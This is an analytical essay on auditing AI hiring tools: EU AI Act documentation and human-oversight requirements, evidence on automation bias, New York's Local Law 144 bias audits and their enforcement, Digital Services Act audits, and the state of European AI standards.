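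Annex IV requires the reasons behind key design choices, but not an assurance case. The Fraunhofer catalogue comes closer, because assessors use the evidence they collect to argue that a system meets each criterion. But a provider that writes its own case has an incentive to look for favourable evidence, so an assessor must be able to identify what would prove a claim wrong, which takes more skill than following a checklist.

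### What documentation is good for

Writing documentation makes a provider examine its own product. Autischer and colleagues had to find demographic data because the catalogue included questions about fairness, and they report that the questions guided their improvements to the model. Punzi and colleagues also intended their questions to make developers reflect. Neither team measured whether such questions have this effect in an ordinary company, where the person completing the form may have no authority to change the product.

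A file also preserves evidence for litigation. If a rejected applicant sued in 2029 and a signed report from 2027 showed that the provider knew about the 35 per cent figure for qualified women and sold the tool anyway, the provider would struggle to claim ignorance. If the file contained no figure for women, a court could ask why, since Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. The applicant might first need a court order to see the file, because the authorities cannot simply hand it over.

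Later inspections also depend on the file. Verma and colleagues count incomplete records of development and validation among the main obstacles to auditing AI. By the time an inspector arrives, the provider may have deleted the training data and the engineers may have left, but the file should still identify the version, test data and metric the provider used. If the test data survive, the inspector can repeat the test. If the tool then selects 20 per cent of qualified women instead of the reported 35, the regulator can challenge the provider without waiting for a harmonised standard.

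## When human oversight can be tested

Repeating a provider's test shows how a tool performs on its own, but most employers will use it together with a recruiter who can disagree with it. The AI Act relies on that person to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The design must enable them to:

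- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

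Neither article specifies how to measure whether oversight is effective, and European standards bodies are still drafting the standard that covers it. The wording on automation bias is so open-ended that a provider could try to keep recruiters "aware" of the tendency with an on-screen warning. A recruiter could read that warning every morning and still accept every ranking.

### Presence, authority and better outcomes

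A company that says its system has human oversight may mean that a person is present when the system produces its output, that this person has the authority and time to change the output, or that the person's review improves outcomes. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A company can show that a person is present with little more than a name. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Showing that the person has authority and time takes more work, but a company can do it with job descriptions, training records, staffing figures and a working override button. None of this evidence shows whether reviewers recognise a wrong output.

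The authority to intervene is of little use to a human overseer who has no time to act. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece written before the Act became law, describes the case of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. An operator in the car could take control, but the car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

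Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose approval a process requires from a person who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them. They argue that oversight requires the power to correct and the preparation to use it well. A recruiter who must click "approve" on every shortlist, and always does, is part of the process but does not oversee it. A colleague who checks samples and can suspend the tool may be a better overseer, even though most shortlists go out without her review.

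Checklists mostly cover the overseer's presence and authority. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of likely items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. It warns that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company writes afterwards.

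### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions about whether to interview an applicant, and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, which removes 200. They also wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285. The number of errors rises from 500 to 585, even though the reviewers are present, have the authority to overturn decisions and use it.

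Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × w

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. To break even, the reviewers would have to catch 57 per cent of the errors, or wrongly overturn only about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions.

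The result also depends on the tool. The same reviewers, with the same two rates, improve a poor tool and make a good one worse:

| Tool's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Oversight does more harm than good when the tool's error rate is below about 7 per cent. A provider that improves its tool could therefore make oversight harmful without changing anything about the reviewers. In practice the two rates would probably change as well, since people may check a tool less carefully once they trust it.

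The inequality treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often wrong. In the original example, review is still worthwhile if each error it removes does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as each error it adds. The AI Act reflects a judgement of this kind in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

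Suppose 500 of 10,000 face matches are false and two reviewers work independently, each with the rates above. False matches get through only if both reviewers miss them, so 180 remain, compared with 300 after a single review. But two reviewers also block about 561 correct matches, compared with 285 for one. The second reviewer is worth having if wrongly stopping someone is more than 2.3 times as bad as blocking a correct match, which seems safe to assume in most settings. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers tend to trust the same misleading matches.

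### Experiments with recruiters, lenders and clinicians

The Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether professionals correct a discriminatory tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" one, which did not.

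In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 474 received advice from the fair AI, 477 received advice from the generic AI, and 460 received no advice. The researchers told participants who received advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

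Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI. Without advice, they favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias in favour of Germans. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so its advice may have been better here than it would be for new ones. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In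 terms of the inequality, the participants had both problems, because they overturned useful advice and still absorbed some of the discrimination. In interviews, they asked for more guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

Choosing between strangers using six characteristics is much simpler than real recruitment, but medical studies with more realistic tasks also find that wrong advice does harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced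 readers. These figures show how far people can be misled. They don't measure how often it happens, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases might not stay in use for long.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure does not show whether they made more or fewer errors overall than they would have made alone. Assistance can increase or reduce total errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level participants reached without advice.

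Results for one group of reviewers may not hold for another. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The effort needed to make a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An employer that makes recruiters write a paragraph to justify each override, but not each agreement, may be creating the same problem.

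### Can oversight rules protect flawed tools?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that they assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong. According to the research he reviewed, most people are bad at this, and neither explanations nor training reliably fix it. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

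He then argued that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, partly because judges could depart from them. But in several US jurisdictions, judges who departed from such tools' recommendations often did so to detain people recommended for release. Oversight rules can also shift blame from the officials who chose the tool to the front-line workers who failed to correct it.

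Some regulators treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of real oversight. Green found guidance under which decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The reviewers in the worked example would do well by this measure because they made 485 overrides, but 285 of those were mistakes. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs so many corrections.

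One objection is that much of the evidence comes from people who had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no such stake, on tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. This weakens the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but wrong advice still misled the radiologists, who were experts doing a familiar task.

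Evidence from real recruitment is also favourable. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. An AI suggested candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could look at its list or skip it. The researchers compared women with men using a measure close to the impact ratio. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.813, and those who looked at it and then searched for more candidates reached 0.854.

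The recruiters seem to have corrected part of the AI's bias, and their later searches were even more balanced, at 0.876. But they chose when to use the list, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result. Jobindex also hid names, photos and gender from the recruiters, which many employers do not do. The ratio does not show whether the recruiters contacted the most suitable people. Kaya works for Jobindex, though the company's position also gave the researchers access to data that outsiders rarely see.

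Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can have several layers. Some people would check individual outputs as they appear, others would look for patterns across many outputs, and others would enforce legal duties. This approach suits the CV tool well because a recruiter who sees one applicant at a time cannot notice the gap between qualified men and women, but an analyst with the monthly totals can.

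Green's criticism concerns human judgement at the moment of a decision, so the layered approach avoids part of it. His own proposal also leaves more room for oversight than his criticism suggests. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before they adopt it. An agency could offer evidence like the Jobindex study. Together, these findings suggest that review helps in some settings and harms in others, and that a regulator cannot tell which from a description of the reviewer's role.

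### What a testable requirement would specify

A standard could require testing reviewers with seeded errors. Testers would place cases with known answers in a reviewer's normal queue, some with correct outputs and some with wrong ones, and remove them before they affected a real applicant. The wrong outputs should resemble mistakes the tool makes, such as marking applicants down for part-time work. The correct outputs matter just as much, because without them a reviewer could pass the test by overturning everything.

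The test should report the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overturn, both overall and for groups such as men and women. Recording each reviewer's judgement before and after the advice would help explain failures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often a wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same before-and-after design to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified aircraft in ten scenarios, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

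Such a test has to be large. Suppose that reviewers perform exactly as in the worked example on 2,000 test cases, 100 of which contain errors. The best estimate is that review adds 85 errors per 10,000 cases, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 fewer errors to about 172 more. At two minutes a case, the test would take about 67 hours, and testers still could not quite tell whether review does harm. They could estimate the detection rate more precisely by including more errors, but reviewers who keep seeing wrong outputs may become unusually suspicious.

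The standard would also need to fix the test conditions. A recruiter who must check 400 CVs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so a test in a quiet room with ten minutes per CV would be weak evidence of how well they do that job. Specifying the time per case is not enough, because *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is mixed. Testers should run the test at the normal workload, record the time per case, and treat the result as valid only for similar conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design before interface design.

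This divides the work between the two companies. Before sale, a provider can test whether trained recruiters can catch errors with its interface, but it cannot know how many CVs the deployer will give them. Only the deployer can measure that, and it would have to repeat the test while the tool is in use, because both tools and habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back. A test in the first month would have given a wrong impression of how they used the tool in the second year. An update to the tool, a change of staff or a heavier workload would each be a good reason to test again.

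Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is expensive and that results may not transfer between settings. They suggest combining it with checklists, for example by testing when a checklist gives no clear answer. That would save small employers some money, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer, as it would for the reviewers who increased the number of errors from 500 to 585. Some direct measurement seems necessary for tools that affect many people.

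A standard would still have to specify how well human oversight must work, and Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". The standard could at least require that review not increase the total harm from errors, with the weight of each type of error stated in advance. Testers also need to know the right answers, and for CVs those depend on disputed judgements about who is qualified.

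### Dignity, appeals and responsibility

Error rates leave out some reasons for wanting a person involved. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A rejected applicant may want someone to listen to her circumstances and take responsibility for the decision, even if the result stays the same.

Many applicants seem to want a human to make the final hiring decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose repeatedly between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision, and about 28 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10 rather than 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

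The right to have a person reconsider a rejection added about 16 points, and it was worth roughly the same whether the system made few or many mistakes. If applicants valued appeals only as a way to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. But participants were choosing between written descriptions, and Wang and colleagues did not tell them how often an appeal would succeed. People might value an appeal less if they knew that it almost never changed anything.

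The objection is therefore a good reason not to judge oversight by error rates alone, but companies should still measure them. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a review that adds errors can work against that aim. A recruiter with 72 seconds per CV also can't offer much empathy. Holding her responsible for mistakes she had no real chance to catch would be unfair and would protect whoever set the workload.

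Some of these other purposes can be checked too. A regulator could ask whether rejected applicants receive reasons they can understand, how long they wait for a person to respond, whether that person can change the decision, and how often they do. If an employer found that routine review of every CV adds errors while appeals correct them, it could move its recruiters to handling appeals and monitoring the tool's overall results. Baum and Laux's account of oversight would allow this, since it doesn't require an overseer to take part in every decision. But EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so the employer might still have to keep a person in the routine process.

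## Audits required by law before auditing standards existed

Some laws require an audit by an outsider because an employer that tests its own reviewers has an interest in the result. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires one for hiring and promotion software, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law and its rules specify what auditors must calculate, but they set no pass mark and don't require anyone to check that an auditor is competent. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, requires yearly independent audits of services with more than 45 million users. Auditors must give an opinion on compliance, but the Act largely lets them choose the criteria.

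### What a New York bias audit contains

In New York City, an employer or employment agency may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it starts using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The employer has these duties even if a vendor built the tool, though a vendor may commission an audit that several customers share.

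The city's rules require auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. The ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects applicants, or scoring rates if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The summary must give the ratios, the numbers used to calculate them, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

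These rules would settle the two assessors' dispute over the CV tool. The published ratio for women would be 0.83, and nobody would have to calculate the 0.70 for qualified applicants. But the rules do not set a minimum acceptable ratio. According to the city's June 2023 guidance, Local Law 144 requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although laws against discrimination still apply. One of the sample audits in the city's rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that sample, 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

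The scoring rate can also miss large differences near the top of a ranking. If a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers and 75 of them are men, it selects 12.5 per cent of the men and 6.25 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.50. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the law's measures for not representing how employers use these tools.

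The rules define an independent auditor mainly by what disqualifies one, such as having helped build the tool, working for the employer or vendor, or having a financial interest in either. They require no qualifications, and the city neither approves nor lists auditors. Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave auditors, or some future standards body, to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

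### How employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each, but not if it gives the same tool's score 30 per cent and one interview 40 per cent. Applicants cannot see how an employer weights these criteria.

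The city had first proposed a broader definition. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues (2024) analyzed public comments and found that industry lobbying helped shape the final one. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an article from the state's society of accountants, quotes an auditor who said many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". That reasoning is incomplete, because the definition also covers tools that substantially assist a decision. It also lets an employer avoid the audit by citing a recruiter's involvement, even if the recruiter never disagrees with the tool.

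For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about other parts of the job market. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

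These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because an employer without a posted report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may prefer to keep its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some behaviour that a count of reports does not show.

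Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Auditors may have reasons to stress the need for the audits they sell, but the published results fit their account. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8.

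### What the posted audits show

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier result, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted whole audits. For example, the city's model audit of a CV-screening tool has one ratio below 0.8 out of 23, which is enough for the whole audit to count towards the 53 per cent. That ratio, 0.79, is for a group of 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

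Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Let s be the number of people in a group whom the tool selected, n the number of known applicants in the group, and x the number of applicants with missing data. If all the missing people belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

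s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the CV tool assessed 50 more applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 100/450, or 22 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.74. If it selected them all, the ratio would instead be 1.11. So even when about 5 per cent of applicants withhold their sex, an auditor cannot be certain whether the tool's ratio is above or below 0.8.

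Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. A ratio above 0.8 therefore proves little when many applicants are missing from it, though neither result shows that the tools discriminate.

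Some auditors used test data that could not have revealed a problem. At least one audit used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores. With random scores, men and women are selected at about the same rate, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 in a large enough sample, however biased the real tool is. Other auditors departed from the definition of the ratio, which puts the highest selection rate in the denominator. No ratio should therefore exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreement about which groups can serve as the comparison. An auditor might, for example, exclude a very small group from the comparison but still report its ratio.

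An audit may also contain little information about the employer that posts it, because employers can pool their data even if they use the tool for different jobs and with different cut-offs. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from any one employer. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, in some cases without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights, but the team published its data and code so others can check the findings.

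The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described some of the same problems. They had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that the loose rules would let less scrupulous competitors pick favourable figures. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the same research as evidence of disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

### The Comptroller's review

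The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have caught some of these faults by reading the posted reports. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The briefing also reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

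Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. Both offices looked at companies that the Cornell and ACLU researchers had already identified as having published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that posted nothing.

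The gap between one and 17 has more than one explanation. If the department overlooked missing figures, its review was careless. But careful officials might still disagree about auditors' methods, because the city has no standard for them. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first claim is weak, since applicants seldom know whether a tool has assessed them and most of those who phoned would not have reached the department.

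According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, closer reviews of bias audits, and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

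The department has since gained more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early focus includes algorithmic decisions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

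It is less clear how much has changed for Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they published in 2025. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still said compliance would tighten if the department carried out the recommendations. None of the promised changes adds a pass mark or a check on auditors' competence.

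### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, auditors assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether each very large platform complies with its obligations, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the article's possible opinions as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform must then take the steps needed to carry them out, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), whereas a bad result in New York has no such consequences.

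Reaching the opinion is the difficult part, although some duties are easy to check. For example, platforms must offer users a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, and an auditor can look for it in the settings. But platforms must also "diligently" assess the systemic risks their services create and take measures against them, so the auditor has to decide how much analysis is diligent and how much mitigation is enough. A European regulator will face the same problem with "appropriate" accuracy.

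The European Commission used its powers under the Act to supplement Article 37 with detailed rules, called a delegated regulation. In an early draft, described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the Commission told auditors to consider three risks used in financial auditing. Inherent risk is the chance that a breach would occur if the platform had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the safeguards miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three. With an inherent risk of 80 per cent and a control risk of 50 per cent, an auditor who accepts a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a serious breach can tolerate a detection risk of 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent.

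Sampling calculations help an auditor decide how much to test, but only after someone has defined a serious breach. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions about reported posts and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On a platform that makes ten million such decisions a year, that would be 100,000 mistakes. One auditor could consider this reasonable assurance, while another might demand a sample ten times as large. They would also have to agree on which posts are illegal before counting mistakes. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) is about sampling and the legal analysis of content.

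A few large accounting firms do much of this work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. EY also audited Google Search, YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest. A firm with that many clients can apply the same criteria to all of them, which would make its opinions easier to compare. But the criteria would come from a private firm that depends on the platforms for its fees. A "positive" opinion from EY also might not mean the same as one from KPMG, and outsiders cannot fully check whether it does because they see only the non-confidential versions of the reports.

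### Which of these failures standards could fix

Standards would help most with the quality of the audits. A standard for New York could forbid random test scores, specify the comparison group, require a range that allows for missing data, set a minimum number of applicants, and describe what an auditor has to know. But the city had already defined the impact ratio, and auditors still published ratios above 1. An accreditation body would have to test auditors against the standard and be able to exclude those who ignore it.

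The lack of a pass mark is only partly a technical problem, because lawmakers have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable and what happens to a tool that exceeds it. Under the Digital Services Act, a negative audit opinion has consequences, but the act doesn't fully specify how auditors should reach one. New York's law specifies a measure but sets no consequences for the result.

Standards would do little to fix the law's unclear scope. A standard could describe how to measure a tool's influence, for example by comparing its scores with the employer's final decisions, but employers would still apply the test to themselves in private. The city could do more by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator for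 a public repository. If the repository also included the explanations, an employer's failure to file either document would be evidence of a violation.

The order of these reforms also matters. If New York made 0.8 a binding threshold without first changing the definition of a covered tool, the employers with the worst ratios would have the strongest reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The published results might then look better while hiring stayed the same.

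Weak enforcement is mostly due to a lack of money, staff and will. Standards could speed up the work, since a regulator that received audits in a common electronic format could flag every ratio above 1 within seconds. But they would not have connected the Comptroller's test callers to the right department, nor would they require the city to look for employers that have posted nothing.

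## Technical standards: what exists, what is late and who decides

New York City wrote the formula for its bias audits into its own rules. For the AI Act, EU lawmakers left that kind of detail to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Only one of the committee's standards has legal effect so far. It covers quality management and does not specify how accurate or fair an AI system must be.

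### Four kinds of standard

An assessor of a lift door lock relies on several kinds of standard, often within the same document. Vocabulary standards define terms, so that two laboratories mean the same thing by "locking element". Management standards set an organisation's procedures, such as who must approve a design change. Test methods describe how to measure something, for example by running a lock through a million cycles. Performance thresholds set the result a product must achieve, such as 7 millimetres of engagement.

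To judge a product, an assessor needs a test method and a threshold, but most published AI standards offer terms or procedures instead. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts, while ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard, EN 18286, deal with management. JTC 21 is preparing a guide to its own standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide will explain key terms and how the documents relate, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

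Some test methods exist. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure and report the performance of software that sorts items into classes, and the ISO/IEC 19795 series does the same for biometric systems such as face recognition. These documents help two laboratories get the same result from the same system, but they don't specify which measure matters most or what score is good enough.

Committees probably find it easier to agree on procedures than on thresholds. A rule that a named person must approve every test report suits a hospital as well as a bank. Setting a threshold requires them to agree about a particular use, the people it affects and how much harm is tolerable.

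### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The European Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard and the Act understand risk differently. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission called this difference "foundational".

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally considers in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose the CV tool's provider knows that the tool misses many qualified women, but its customers have not noticed and sales are growing. Measured against the company's objectives, the risk could look small. Under the Act's definition, the risk depends on the harm to the women. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 do also assess how their AI systems affect individuals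 and society, but they have wide freedom to decide what to do about the results.

EN 18286 is narrower and more closely tied to the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any organisation that provides AI systems. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

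The substantive requirements for the system itself are in Articles 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (logging), 13 (transparency), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). None of these articles has a harmonised standard of its own yet.

Under Article 17, if harmonised standards don't cover all of those requirements, the provider's quality management system must state how the provider will meet them instead. A provider that follows EN 18286 today therefore has to write its own method for measuring accuracy. An auditor can confirm that the provider approved and followed that method, but has no agreed measure or threshold to judge it by.

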